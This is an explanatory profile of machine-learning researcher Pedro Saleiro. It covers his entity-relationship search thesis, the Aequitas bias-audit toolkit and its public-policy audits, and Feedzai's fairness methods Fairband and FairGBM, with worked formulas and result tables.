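# Pedro Saleiro: research career from the University of Porto to Feedzai's FATE group and Opnova

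## Career outline and doctoral research at Porto

Pedro Saleiro is a Portuguese machine-learning researcher who works mainly on fairness in automated decisions. Saleiro was lead author of the paper on Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently. Saleiro later built a research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company in Lisbon. Saleiro's earlier doctoral research was about how to search the web for people and organisations, and for the ties between them.

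Saleiro arrived at the Faculty of Engineering of the University of Porto in October 2012. Carlos Soares supervised the doctorate, with Eduarda Mendes Rodrigues as co-supervisor. Saleiro's thesis, *Entity Retrieval and Text Mining for Online Reputation Monitoring* (2017), appeared under the full surname Saleiro da Cruz. In it, Saleiro credits Mendes Rodrigues with a decisive part in securing a summer internship at Microsoft Research. There Saleiro began working with Natasa Milic-Frayling, a co-author of the main search papers.

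By 2018 Saleiro was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago, working with the data scientist Rayid Ghani. *Entity-Relationship Search over the Web* (Saleiro, Milic-Frayling and colleagues, 2018) presents the thesis's main search model again and gives Chicago as Saleiro's address. Saleiro joined Feedzai in 2019. A speaker biography from that year, PyCon DE's *Pedro Saleiro*, lists Saleiro as a data science manager leading FATE, then a new group. The Org, a business directory and not the most reliable source, lists dates starting in June 2019 and gives Saleiro's title at Feedzai as senior director of AI research. Saleiro has since left the company, and press reports from autumn 2024 name Saleiro as a co-founder of the start-up Opnova.

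### Scores, cut-offs and mistakes

Search engines, fraud detectors and bias audits share a vocabulary that is easiest to explain with search. Suppose someone wants a program to list the soccer players among ten names. The program gives each name a score for how likely it is to belong to a soccer player. Each name also has a label, which records whether the person really is one, and in this example four are. To turn the scores into a list, someone has to choose a cut-off, which can be a threshold (every name scoring above 0.5, for example) or a top k (the k highest-scoring names, whatever their scores).

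If k is 5 and three of the five selected names are soccer players, the other two are false positives. The one soccer player left off the list is a false negative. Precision, the share of selected names that are correct, is 3/5, or 60%. Recall, the share of all soccer players who made the list, is 3/4, or 75%. Selecting all ten names would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 40%.

### Searching for pairs instead of pages

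Online reputation monitoring means using software to measure how a politician, a company or a product comes across online. In 2017 it mostly meant counting mentions of a name and judging whether their tone was good or bad. Saleiro da Cruz thought this too narrow, partly because one organization's conduct can affect the reputation of another connected to it. Apple's reputation suffered when Foxconn, one of its contractors, faced accusations of exploiting Chinese workers. A chart of Apple mentions does not show which other American technology companies have contracts with Chinese manufacturers.

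The answer to such a question is a set of linked names. Saleiro calls the task of finding them entity-relationship retrieval, where an entity is a person, organisation, place or other nameable thing. The RELink project's web page, *Entity-Relationship Retrieval*, gives the example of "Silicon Valley companies founded by Harvard graduates", a query that should return a list of company–founder pairs. Structured databases of facts could already answer some such questions, but only for relationships defined in advance, such as "child of" or "works for". Saleiro wanted to allow any wording found in text, including "criticizes" and "hits back".

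The method requires a query to be split into sub-queries, a step Saleiro left to the user or to other software. A query for pairs of entities has three sub-queries, one for each entity and one for the relationship, and a query for triples has five. For example, "Which spiritual leader won the same award as a US vice president?" is a query for triples. Its answer joins the pair Dalai Lama–Nobel Peace Prize to the pair Nobel Peace Prize–Al Gore.

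An ordinary search engine matches a query against pages, but evidence about one person is scattered over many pages. Early fusion gathers that evidence before anyone searches. It combines all the sentences that mention an entity into one pseudo-document. For every two entities that appear in the same sentence, it also builds a pseudo-document from the words between their names. It stores the entity and pair pseudo-documents in separate indexes, then runs the entity sub-queries against the first and the relationship sub-query against the second. Any standard ranking formula can score the three parts, and a pair's score is their sum. Adding the scores is justified if the two entities are independent of each other given the relationship, because the probability that the pair fits the query is then a product of three terms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

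The thesis works through the query "soccer players who dated a top model" with invented counts. For each word t of a sub-query, a pseudo-document D earns

log₁₀ [ (f(t, D) + μ · f(t, C) / |C|) / (|D| + μ) ]

Here f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in D, and |D| is the length of D. The same counts for the whole index are f(t, C) and |C|. The constant μ prevents one missing word from making the score minus infinity. Cristiano Ronaldo's pseudo-document has 5,000 words, 800 of them "soccer". The entity index has 100,000 words, 3,000 of them "soccer", and μ is 1,500. The fraction is therefore (800 + 45) / 6,500 = 0.13, and its logarithm is −0.886. "Player" adds −0.849, for a total of −1.735. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

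| Pair | "soccer players" | "top model" | "dated" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo, Irina Shayk | −1.735 | −1.909 | −0.413 | −4.057 |
| Luís Figo, Helen Svedin | −1.829 | −1.891 | −0.493 | −4.213 |
| Tom Brady, Gisele Bündchen | −2.796 | −1.928 | −0.318 | −5.042 |

These figures come from applying the formula to the thesis's counts. The printed "top model" scores differ, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the pairs rank in the same order either way. Brady and Bündchen have the best score for "dated" but rank last because "soccer" never occurs in Brady's pseudo-document. Lionel Messi has the best soccer score (−1.695) but is excluded because no pair containing him matches "dated".

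Late fusion keeps one ordinary index of pages, scores each page against each sub-query, and only then assigns that page's scores to the entities on it. It takes little work to add to an existing search engine, but it is slower per query and ignores how far apart two names are on the page. In the thesis's toy example, one page mentions Brady, Bündchen and the model Adriana Lima along with the word "dated", so two false pairs with Lima end up in the ranking. Saleiro formulated late fusion but did not test it.

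Saleiro went further with the Entity-Relationship Dependence Model, which adds word order and learned weights to early fusion. Besides matching single words, it checks whether neighbouring words of a sub-query appear side by side in the pseudo-document, whether they appear in any order within a window of eight words, and whether each entity belongs to the pair. The score is a weighted sum of these features. The program learns the weights from queries with known answers, adjusting one at a time while holding the others fixed. The model is based on a Markov random field, a graph in which each node depends directly only on its neighbours. It does not account for the direction of a relationship, so if a user asks whom A criticized and B criticized A, the pair still counts as a match.

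### The test on 50 million web pages

Testing any of this required queries with known answers, and few existed. The two earlier collections had 28 and 70 queries, neither with a complete list of correct answers. In *RELink*, Saleiro, Milić-Frayling and colleagues (2017) used Wikipedia tables, where each column is a type of entity and each row is an answer. They filtered 95,569 list pages down to 1,795 suitable tables and sampled 600 across subjects. Six annotators then wrote the queries. For the table of Grammy awards for album of the year, for example, the program picked the columns "winner" and "work", and a person described the relationship between them. The collection has 381 queries for pairs and 219 for triples, with an average of 58.5 correct answers each.

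The text came from ClueWeb09-B, a set of 50 million popular English web pages in which other software had already linked names to entities. Published counts of the entities differ. *Early Fusion Strategy for Entity-Relationship Retrieval* (Saleiro, Milić-Frayling and colleagues, 2017) reports 4.1 million entities from a copy of Wikipedia and 71.7 million pairs from ClueWeb09-B. For the thesis, Saleiro took both from ClueWeb09-B, which yielded 1.7 million entities and again 71.7 million pairs.

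The main measure is mean average precision. Each query's score is the average, over all its correct answers, of the precision at the rank where each answer appears, with missed answers counted as zero. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries, and a perfect system scores 1. Saleiro da Cruz ran two comparisons, both on queries for pairs only. The first used at most 200 text extracts per entity or pair to save computing time, and the second had no limit.

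| Query set | Early fusion (capped) | Dependence model (capped) | Best baseline (uncapped) | Dependence model (uncapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQ, 28 queries | 0.251 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.311 |
| COMPLEX, 60 queries | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.059 | 0.288 |
| RELink | 0.019 (381 queries) | 0.021 (381 queries) | 0.045 (100 queries) | 0.125 (100 queries) |
| QALD-2, 79 queries | not run | not run | 0.087 | 0.152 |

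The uncapped comparison shows statistically significant gains on every set, but none of the baselines combined an entity index with a pair index. The capped comparison shows what word order and learned weights add to the two indexes, and that gain is tiny and not significant. The evidence therefore supports having two indexes but gives little reason to add the more elaborate model on top of them. Saleiro concedes this for general-purpose queries.

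All these figures are low in absolute terms, and even on ERQ, the best case, only about two of the first ten pairs were correct. The lowest score, 0.125 on RELink, comes from the 100 queries whose answers the indexes covered best. ClueWeb09-B lacked many of the pairs in the Wikipedia tables. Saleiro and colleagues also found that the system handled dates poorly. A search for Australian films of 1981, for example, returned Australian films from other years. They suspected that limiting the search to the first 20,000 results also excluded correct pairs. The relationship "located in", which occurs in 140 of the 600 queries, is so common on the web that the right pairs may have ranked below that limit.

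### Tweets, share prices and polls

The other half of the thesis concerns TexRep, a framework that collects tweets and news, discards texts about the wrong entity, rates sentiment and aggregates the results over time. An earlier version ran on the backend of the website for POPSTAR, a project that tracked political opinion in Portugal.

Filtering out irrelevant texts is hard because a tweet containing the word "Cameron" may be about a prime minister, a film director or a company. Saleiro's team came first at RepLab 2013, a competition on this problem with 61 entities and about 90,000 test tweets. The best system that Saleiro da Cruz reports classified 90.8% of the tweets correctly, against 87.1% for the organisers' baseline. These accuracy figures make the systems look better than they are, because about 78% of the test tweets concerned the right entity and a program that always answered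 "related" would have been right that often. On the competition's official measure, which takes more account of the rarer class, the system scored 0.49 against the baseline's 0.33. Music, with names like "The Script" and "The Wanted", was the hardest category.

The financial sentiment task at the 2017 SemEval competition was to rate short texts about companies from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Saleiro's system reached a cosine similarity with the human ratings (where 1 is full agreement) of 0.69 on investors' short messages and 0.68 on news headlines. It placed fourth on the messages by one of the metrics. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, scored 0.61 by themselves on the messages but only 0.04 on the headlines. Saleiro attributed the low headline score to a smaller set of training headlines.

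The attempts to predict events were less successful. In one, Saleiro and Soares tried to forecast whether a public figure would get more Twitter mentions than usual, using news from that morning or the previous day. They trained on 24 months of data at a time and tested on every day of 2015, for three politicians and three football figures. When they defined "high" as above the median, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 for the politicians and from 0.32 to 0.45 for Cristiano Ronaldo. If half the days were high, calling every day high would score 0.67, so even the politicians' results are a modest success. Earlier news articles could not be used to predict reactions to live events, such as Ronaldo scoring three goals, because people tweet about them immediately.

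In the poll study, Saleiro's team used 232,979 tweets about Portuguese party leaders from the bailout years to predict the monthly polls of 2013 for five parties. Predicting the level of support directly gave an average error of 3.1 percentage points at best. Predicting the change since the last poll reduced the error to 0.63 points, but this was still slightly worse than the 0.61 from simply repeating the last poll. Small errors were easy to get because support never moved by more than 3 points from one month to the next. The tweets were also lopsided, with the classifier marking only 121 of 106,977 mentions of the leader of the governing PSD as positive.

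Saleiro acknowledges several limits in the thesis. Labelled data was so scarce that most tasks had no second data source or language for checking the results, and the thesis covered so many tasks that it treated some in little depth. Nobody ran a user study. Saleiro designed the pair search for news and social media but never measured its accuracy on either, for lack of queries with known answers. The closest thing to such a test was TimeMachine, a demonstration over 12 million Portuguese news articles, which won the best demo award at a European information retrieval conference in 2016.

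## Chicago: the Aequitas toolkit and its audits of public-policy models

At the University of Chicago, Saleiro worked at the Center for Data Science and Public Policy, where Ghani's team built predictive models for government agencies and non-profits. In the 2019 PyCon DE tutorial *Fairness in decision-making with AI*, Saleiro compared the center to a small consulting group inside the university. Many of its models ranked people by risk so that agencies with limited staff could decide whom to deal with first. The team released Aequitas in May 2018 to check such rankings for bias.

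*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes the toolkit and reports three audits. Kit Rodolfa is one of the paper's eight authors, although the citation recommended on the Aequitas package page omits Rodolfa. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani also wrote the chapter on bias and fairness in a Routledge textbook, and Rodolfa later led two studies relevant to how far the 2018 results can be trusted.

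### Johnson County: who receives the prediction

Saleiro worked on a project to help people with mental-health problems who kept returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. Police answering an emergency call would often arrest someone in the middle of a breakdown. The county already sent mental-health workers on some calls, but that helped only once a crisis had begun. The team linked records from the jail, the ambulance service and the mental health center to predict which people jailed in the past three years would return within the next year. Mental-health staff could then phone or visit them and offer care.

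Saleiro warned that police might use the same predictions to arrest people who had not yet done anything. The predictions and the full linked data went only to the mental-health service, not to the police or the courts.

The project began in 2016, before Saleiro's time in Chicago. Bauman (2017) describes an early version that identified the 200 people most at risk. The project also received an award from the National Association of Counties (NACo, *Early Intervention System*, 2017). *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025), which Saleiro did not co-author, evaluates the project through a randomised trial that started in May 2019. Staff tried to contact people in one arm, while people in the other got only the county's usual services.

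In the highest-risk group, 51% of those without the extra outreach were back in jail within a year, so the model was good at finding people at risk. The outreach raised the share using the county's mental-health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16%, but the evidence that it kept people out of jail is weaker. The share who went back to jail fell by 3.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and average time in jail fell by about 12 days, from 44 (p = 0.08). The pandemic disrupted both the outreach and the policing during the follow-up year.

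### How an audit works

An Aequitas audit starts from a table with one row per person. Each row holds the model's score or decision, the label, and the attributes to compare, such as race, sex or age, even if the model did not use them. Users can upload the table to a web page, or run the audit from Python or the command line, which is more practical for checking many candidate models.

Aequitas needs labels only to compare errors, and it treats them as correct. Saleiro called this a weakness because mistakes in labels may affect one group more than others. For example, an employer might train a hiring model on which past recruits were promoted within two years, but promotion depends partly on managers' opinions.

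The program applies the cut-off and sorts the members of each group into true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. It then calculates every rate from these four counts. The false positive rate (FPR) and false discovery rate (FDR) concern people whom the model wrongly selected, while the false negative rate (FNR) and false omission rate (FOR) concern those it wrongly left out. Predicted prevalence, the share of a group that the model selects, does not depend on the labels.

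A group's disparity is its rate divided by that of a reference group, which can be a historically favoured group, the largest group, or the group with the lowest rate. A disparity passes if it lies between τ and 1/τ, where the user chooses τ. The usual choice is 0.8, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.25. Saleiro traced this 80% threshold to American discrimination cases and called it arbitrary.

The tutorial has a made-up example with 20 people, six of whom are truly positive. The model selects the ten people with the highest scores. Eleven people are white and nine are non-white. In each group, the model selects all three positives and two false positives. The table applies the toolkit's formulas to these counts.

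| Measure | Calculation | White | Non-white | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted prevalence | selected / everyone in the group | 5/11 = 0.45 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 1.22 |
| FPR | false positives / truly negative | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1.33 |
| FDR | false positives / selected | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1.00 |
| FNR | false negatives / truly positive | 0/3 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 | undefined |
| FOR | false negatives / unselected | 0/6 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 | undefined |

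The selection passes on FDR but fails on FPR, where the disparity is above 1.25. Each group has two false positives, but these are out of eight white people and six non-white people who should not have been selected.

The test is erratic with groups this small. If the model had wrongly selected one non-white person instead of two, the FPR disparity would be 0.67 and the selection would still fail, but in the other direction. With two white false positives, no number of non-white false positives would pass. Aequitas can test disparities for statistical significance, and its documentation, *The Bias and Fairness Audit Toolkit for Machine Learning*, includes a check on whether small groups explain an apparent unfairness.

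The result also depends on the cut-off. With k at 4, the same model makes no false positives but misses two of the six positives. The result depends on the sample too, since the size and prevalence of each group can change from one week or year to the next. Saleiro suggested repeating audits over a sliding time window, but regarded this as an unsolved problem.

### Choosing a criterion

Before the release, the team tested Aequitas with data scientists and policymakers, and both groups complained that it gave them many measures but no help in choosing between them. The team responded with the fairness tree, a chart of questions that leads to a short list of measures. In Built In's *Could Auditing Tools Help Fight Algorithmic Bias?*, Ghani said that people should not care about all disparities equally.

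The tree begins with a choice between fair selection and fair errors. Fair selection could mean selecting equal numbers from each group, or selecting each group in proportion to its share of the population. Users more concerned with errors must consider whether the labels are trustworthy. If they are not, Saleiro advised looking for people with identical records but different labels, and trying methods that estimate what the label would have been in other circumstances.

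If the labels are good enough, the next step is to consider whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. Punitive interventions harm people selected by mistake, so the relevant measures are FPR and FDR. With assistive interventions, the harm falls on people wrongly left out, so the relevant measures are FNR and FOR. Saleiro advised checking both kinds of error when an intervention is both punitive and assistive. For example, a child-welfare inspection burdens a good parent, but a missed inspection may leave a child in danger.

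Each branch still has more than one measure. Suppose a judge uses a risk score to decide who stays in jail before trial. FPR is the chance that someone who would not reoffend stays in jail anyway. FDR is the share of those in jail who would not have reoffended. A defendant might care more about FPR and a jail administrator about FDR. Equalising both across groups is usually impossible.

The reason is that the rates depend on one another through prevalence. Let p be the prevalence in a group. The model finds a share 1 − FNR of the group's positives, and for each one it finds, it also selects FDR/(1 − FDR) people by mistake. Dividing those mistakes by the number of people in the group whose label is negative gives

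FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same FDR and FNR, their false positive rates can be equal only if p is equal too. The exceptions are models with no false positives or no true positives. In the tutorial's example, p/(1 − p) is 3/8 for white people and 3/6 for non-white people. The second is 1.33 times the first, which matches the FPR disparity in the table. Jon Kleinberg, Alexandra Chouldechova and others had published versions of this result by 2017.

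The best-known real case is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. Saleiro used it as a practice dataset in the tutorial. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) summarises what the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016. Black defendants had nearly twice the FPR of white defendants, and white defendants had roughly twice the FNR of black defendants, yet precision was similar for both groups. Both sides of the dispute over whether the score was biased or fair therefore had correct figures.

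### Three audits

Saleiro and colleagues used the toolkit to audit three models that the Chicago center had built for public agencies. They found biases in all three, but concluded that in most cases the agencies' existing methods were "much more biased". If so, an imperfect model would still be fairer than the existing methods. The published figures support the conclusion about existing methods much less than its wording suggests.

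**Recidivism.** A large city wanted to prepare social-service plans for 150 people likely to face a new criminal case or jail booking within six months. The paper does not name the city, but the cohort size, base rate and precision all match the Los Angeles project in the 2020 case study. Of the 150 people whom the model ranked highest, 73% had a new case or booking in that period. The figure was 43% for the city's own rule, which ranked people by how often they had been in trouble before, and would have been 4.4% for people picked at random.

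The intervention was assistive, so the team compared false omission rates. The rate was 5.6% for African Americans, 4.4% for Hispanics and 3.5% for whites, which gives African Americans a disparity of 1.6 relative to whites. The rate was also twice as high for people aged 18 to 25 as for those aged 36 to 55. The team reported that the city's rule was more biased on both false omission rate and false discovery rate, but left out the detailed results for lack of space.

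The FOR half of that comparison is not very informative, because the programme took only 150 people from a cohort of 415,614, and FOR would be almost the same as prevalence whichever 150 the city chose. In the whole cohort, 18,374 people returned. The model's list contained 109 of them, which leaves an overall FOR of 4.40%. A list with 43% precision would have contained about 65 and left an FOR of 4.41%, and a random list would have left 4.42%.

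This also holds for each group. The paper's percentages imply that the cohort included about 90,000 African Americans. If all 150 places had gone to African Americans who did return, their FOR would have dropped from 5.6% to roughly 5.5%. The disparity of 1.6 reflects how often people in each group returned to the system, and the choice of model could hardly change it. The claim about FDR might still be true, since FDR depends heavily on who is on the list, but there are no figures to check it against.

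Rodolfa and colleagues raised the same objection to FOR in 2020 and instead used recall, the share of a group's returners who got a place. Recall was below 1% for every group because there were so few places, but the ratios between groups were still informative and showed a different pattern of disparities. Recall was similar for black and white people but considerably lower for Hispanic people, even though Hispanic people had filled 41% of the places in the 2018 audit.

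**HIV care.** An HIV clinic wanted to know which patients were likely to drop out of treatment, and could offer extra help to about 10% of them. The clinic is probably the one described in *Predictive Analytics for Retention in Care in an Urban HIV Clinic* (Ramachandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the same center. The audit compared the team's model with rules meant to imitate a clinician's judgement. It is the only audit with error rates for both methods.

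| FOR | Expert rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Men-to-women ratio | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| White patients | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| African-American patients | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| White-to-African-American ratio | 1.39 | 1.19 |

The model is more accurate than the expert rules, with a lower FOR for every group. Saleiro and colleagues treated the lower rates for both men and women as evidence of less bias, but they define bias as a ratio, and the ratio between men and women did not change. The racial gap did narrow, and with τ = 0.8 the model passes on race while the expert rules fail. The audit also found a relatively high FNR among patients aged 18 to 25, which is worrying because they were a high-risk group in the city.

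**Police early warning.** The third model predicted which police officers were at risk of an "adverse" incident, anything from discourtesy to the unjustified use of force, so that the department could offer training or counselling. It flagged 10–15% more of the high-risk officers than the department's existing system, with 40% fewer false positives. The department began using it in November 2017.

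Divorced officers did worst on FDR, and African-American officers were at a smaller disadvantage. On FOR, women, divorced officers, and officers who were African American or of unknown race were at a slight disadvantage. The paper's disparate-impact figures for the police repeat those of the recidivism audit word for word, apparently by mistake, so only the direction of these findings is usable. The paper also has no comparison of bias with the department's old system.

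The racial gap in HIV care is the one clear piece of published support for the claim that existing practice was "much more biased." The claim that the models were more accurate has far stronger support.

### Repairing an unfair ranking

In 2018 Aequitas could measure disparities but had no tools for removing them. A later version, Aequitas Flow, added those tools. Saleiro's tutorial did include advice on how to respond to a bad result, much of it about what to avoid.

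Saleiro called the idea of deleting race or gender from the data the most common misconception in the field, because other information can stand in for the deleted attribute. In the United States, for example, a person's age at first jail booking is highly correlated with ethnicity. Age at first arrest was among the strongest predictors in the Los Angeles model, so deleting race there would have left much of the same information in place. Saleiro recommended keeping race or gender if it helps the model make better predictions, and then checking the results for each group.

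Saleiro also warned against assuming that proportional selection is fair. It does not account for labels, so it can move people who do not need help up the list while others who need it miss out.

Saleiro considered faulty record linkage, which occurs before anyone trains a model, a huge source of bias. If a typing error splits one person's records in two, that person counts twice in the group's size, and each half shows only part of their history. Such errors mattered a good deal for projects like Johnson County's, where the team had to match people across several services.

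Saleiro advised choosing a model by plotting accuracy against disparity for all the candidates. Two models with nearly the same precision can treat groups quite differently, and it may be worth giving up a little precision for a large gain in fairness. He recommended measuring accuracy at the cut-off the agency will actually use. He considered the area under the curve, a popular measure that averages over all possible cut-offs, useless for this purpose.

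If no candidate model is good enough, an agency can set a separate threshold for each group or pay for more places. In the Los Angeles study, equalising recall across groups within the original 150 places lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%. Keeping everyone on the original list and adding people from under-represented groups would have required 218 places.

The Johnson County model needed a similar correction. Among people who went back to jail, white people had been 50% more likely than non-white people to be on the list. Rodolfa and colleagues report that separate thresholds could fix this with no loss of precision. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) likewise disputes the common belief that making a model fairer must make it less accurate.

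Critics of separate thresholds object that two people with the same risk may be treated differently because of their race. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that choosing a fairer but less predictive model has the same effect, because someone loses a place that the more predictive model would have given them, though it is harder to see who. Some American scholars think that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about employment, might rule out adjusting an algorithm's results by race after the fact, while others read the decision more narrowly, as a bar on taking back benefits that people have already received.

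## Feedzai: building fairness into fraud detection

Setting a separate threshold for each group corrects a model after training, but it requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. A bank using this method to equalise errors across ethnic groups would have to ask every applicant's ethnicity. At Feedzai, Saleiro and colleagues worked mostly on the earlier stages, where a company decides which model to train and how to train it.

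Feedzai began with software that monitors payments for fraud, its co-founder Nuno Sebastião said on the podcast Fintech One-On-One. It now also sells identity checks and anti-money-laundering tools. The company claims to protect more than a billion consumers, according to a Pulse 2.0 interview with its chief product officer. Saleiro's new FATE group worked on bias audits and fairness, as well as explaining models' scores, running experiments and making results reproducible, according to a University of Porto seminar biography. A high score at a bank usually leads to a refusal, whereas in Chicago it had often led to an offer of help.

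Pedro Bizarro, Feedzai's co-founder and chief science officer, runs the research department, co-authored the group's main fairness papers, and has been the company's main public voice on fairness. Bizarro taught at the University of Coimbra, where Sebastião was a student, and has worked full-time at Feedzai since 2008, according to CompassList's *Pedro Bizarro*.

### Who pays for a mistake

Most of the group's fairness research used a single case, online applications for an account and credit line at a large European bank. Fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity, spend up to the credit limit and disappear. The bank bears the loss if the model misses a fraudster (a false negative), but if the model flags an honest applicant (a false positive), the bank refuses that person an account. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, point out that the European Union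 regards holding a bank account as a basic right.

With payments, a false positive is a declined purchase. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, note that this does more harm when someone is buying essentials than luxuries. The bank or the cardholder may bear the cost of a missed fraud, depending on who is liable.

The bank in Feedzai's case would accept a false positive rate of at most 5%. Only about 1% of applications were fraudulent, so at that limit most of the applicants refused would be honest. Among 100,000 applications, about 1,000 would be fraudulent and 99,000 honest. A model that caught 68% of the fraud at the 5% limit would stop 680 fraudsters and refuse 4,950 honest applicants, or about seven for each fraudster stopped.

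Older applicants received a disproportionate share of these refusals. About 2% of applications from people over 50 were fraudulent, compared with 1% for younger people. A fraudster's recorded age is often that of an assumed identity, so these figures don't show that older people commit more fraud. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters pose as older people because banks give older customers larger credit lines. As a result, honest older applicants resemble fraudulent ones.

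Refusal is a punitive intervention, so the FATE group followed the fairness tree and compared false positive rates. Its fairness score is the lowest group rate divided by the highest. A score of 100% means equal rates, and 50% means honest people in one group are twice as likely to be refused as those in another.

### Choosing settings for fairness

Before training a model, engineers choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the type of model, the size of its decision trees, or how many legitimate applications to leave out so that fraud is less rare in the training data. Feedzai would train hundreds of models with different settings for a client and keep the one that did best on a measure such as recall. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) introduced Fairband, a search method that also accounts for fairness. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter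 Optimization* (2021) applied the same idea to two other search methods. André Cruz was first author, Saleiro was second, and Saleiro's doctoral supervisor, Carlos Soares, was a co-author.

Each candidate model earns a combined score:

α × recall + (1 − α) × fairness

Training every candidate model on all the data would take a lot of computation, so Fairband adapts Hyperband, an existing method that drops weak candidates early. It starts with 81 random candidates and trains each on 1.2% of the data. It then trains the best 27 on 3.7%, the best nine on 11%, the best three on 33%, and the last one on all of it. Each round takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data.

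Some settings only work well with plenty of data, so small samples can mislead. The search therefore restarts four times, with fewer candidates and larger samples each time: 34 candidates on 3.7% of the data, 15 on 11%, 8 on 33%, and 5 on all of it. In total, it tries 143 candidates using about as much computation as 24 full trainings.

An automatic version of Fairband resets α after every round, using the averages of the candidates so far:

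α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average recall) + 0.5

If average fairness is 0.3 and average recall is 0.6, α becomes 0.35, and fairness counts for nearly twice as much as recall. Cruz and colleagues ran each search 15 times on the bank's data. These are the averages on later applications that the search had not used:

| Search method | Fraud caught | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband, recall only | 68.4% | 35.2% |
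| Fairband, α = 0.5 | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Fairband, automatic α | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Random search, recall only | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| Random search with fairness, α = 0.5 | 62.6% | 68.6% |

In relative terms, automatic Fairband raised fairness by 111% and lowered recall by 6%. For every 1,000 fraudsters, 44 more would get through. Cruz and colleagues calculated that the bank would also approve 411 more honest older applicants a month.

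If both models refuse 5% of honest applicants, the fairer one refuses fewer older people and more younger ones, leaving the total unchanged. If a fifth of honest applicants are older, the fairness scores in the table imply that the refusal rate for honest older people falls from about 10.4% to 6.3%, while the rate for honest younger people rises from about 3.7% to 4.7%. That is probably a better distribution, despite the increase for younger people.

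In a press release that March, Feedzai (2021) called Fairband the world's most advanced framework for AI fairness and promised it to customers from the second quarter. The company claimed an average gain in fairness of up to 93%, with no extra training cost and "near-zero sacrifice in terms of model accuracy". The claim about training cost is reasonable if the customer was going to run a search anyway, but the one about accuracy is harder to accept. Automatic Fairband lost 4.4 percentage points, and Feedzai's own researchers, Jesus and colleagues, wrote that a drop of a few points often means millions in fraud losses.

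### FairGBM: fairness during training

A search can only pick from the models that ordinary training produces, while FairGBM changes the training itself. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *FairGBM*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. Cruz was again first author, and Saleiro was fifth of six authors and one of the paper's two contacts.

FairGBM is a form of gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, one after another. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and a person's score is the sum of what all the trees give. Ordinary gradient boosting tries only to make the prediction error, L, as small as possible. FairGBM does this subject to a condition, which is that no group's false positive rate may be lower than the highest group's by more than a small tolerance. The program turns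 the condition into a penalty and works with the total

L(f) + Σ λ_b × [highest FPR − FPR_b]

Here f is the model, and the sum runs over the groups b. Each multiplier λ_b sets the penalty for a gap between group b and the worst-treated group.

To build the next tree, the program has to calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each person's score would reduce this total. It can't get this from false positive rates, because an honest applicant counts as one mistake above the threshold and none below it. The slope is therefore zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself, where the count jumps.

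Cruz and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve. If s is an honest applicant's score, on a scale where the threshold is 0, the stand-in for a false positive is

ln(1 + eˢ)

Its slope is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which always lies between 0 and 1. At s = −2 the slope is 0.12, and at s = 2 it is 0.88, so the penalty acts most strongly on honest people with high scores.

Training alternates between two steps:

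1. With the multipliers fixed, the program uses the smooth curve to work out which way each score should move, and adds a tree that moves the scores in that direction. If older people have the higher false positive rate, the penalty pushes the scores of honest older applicants down and those of honest younger applicants up.
2. With the trees fixed, the program counts the actual false positives and raises each multiplier in proportion to the gap that remains. The longer a gap lasts, the more it costs.

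The second step uses real counts because the smooth curve gives some mistakes too much weight. For example, an honest applicant with s = 4 counts as about four false positives on the curve, although only one person is refused.

A model that is fair at one threshold may not be fair at another, and the bank needed the threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate. That threshold cannot be known before training, so FairGBM adds the 5% limit as a further condition, and training shifts the scores until the fixed threshold meets it.

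The method's mathematical guarantee applies only to a version that randomly chooses how many of the trees to use for each application, so two identical applicants could get different answers. Using all the trees every time gave similar results in the tests, but without the guarantee.

Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on five sets of American census data and on the bank's applications. One census task was to predict which working adults earned more than $50,000 while keeping false negative rates similar for men and women. FairGBM reached 99.3% fairness and 81.7% accuracy. LightGBM, the standard program on which they built FairGBM, reached 74.6% and 81.1%. The strongest rival fairness method, exponentiated gradient, came close with 93.8% and 81.6% but took ten times as long to train. FairGBM was clearly best on two of the five census tasks and tied with one or more rivals on the other three.

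The bank data was harder. For each method, the team picked models by a weighted sum of recall and fairness, and the table gives results for two weights on recall. The two reweighting methods change how much each training example counts.

| Method | Fraud caught (weight 0.95) | Fairness (weight 0.95) | Fraud caught (weight 0.75) | Fairness (weight 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 66.6% | 80.2% | 65.9% | 87.5% |
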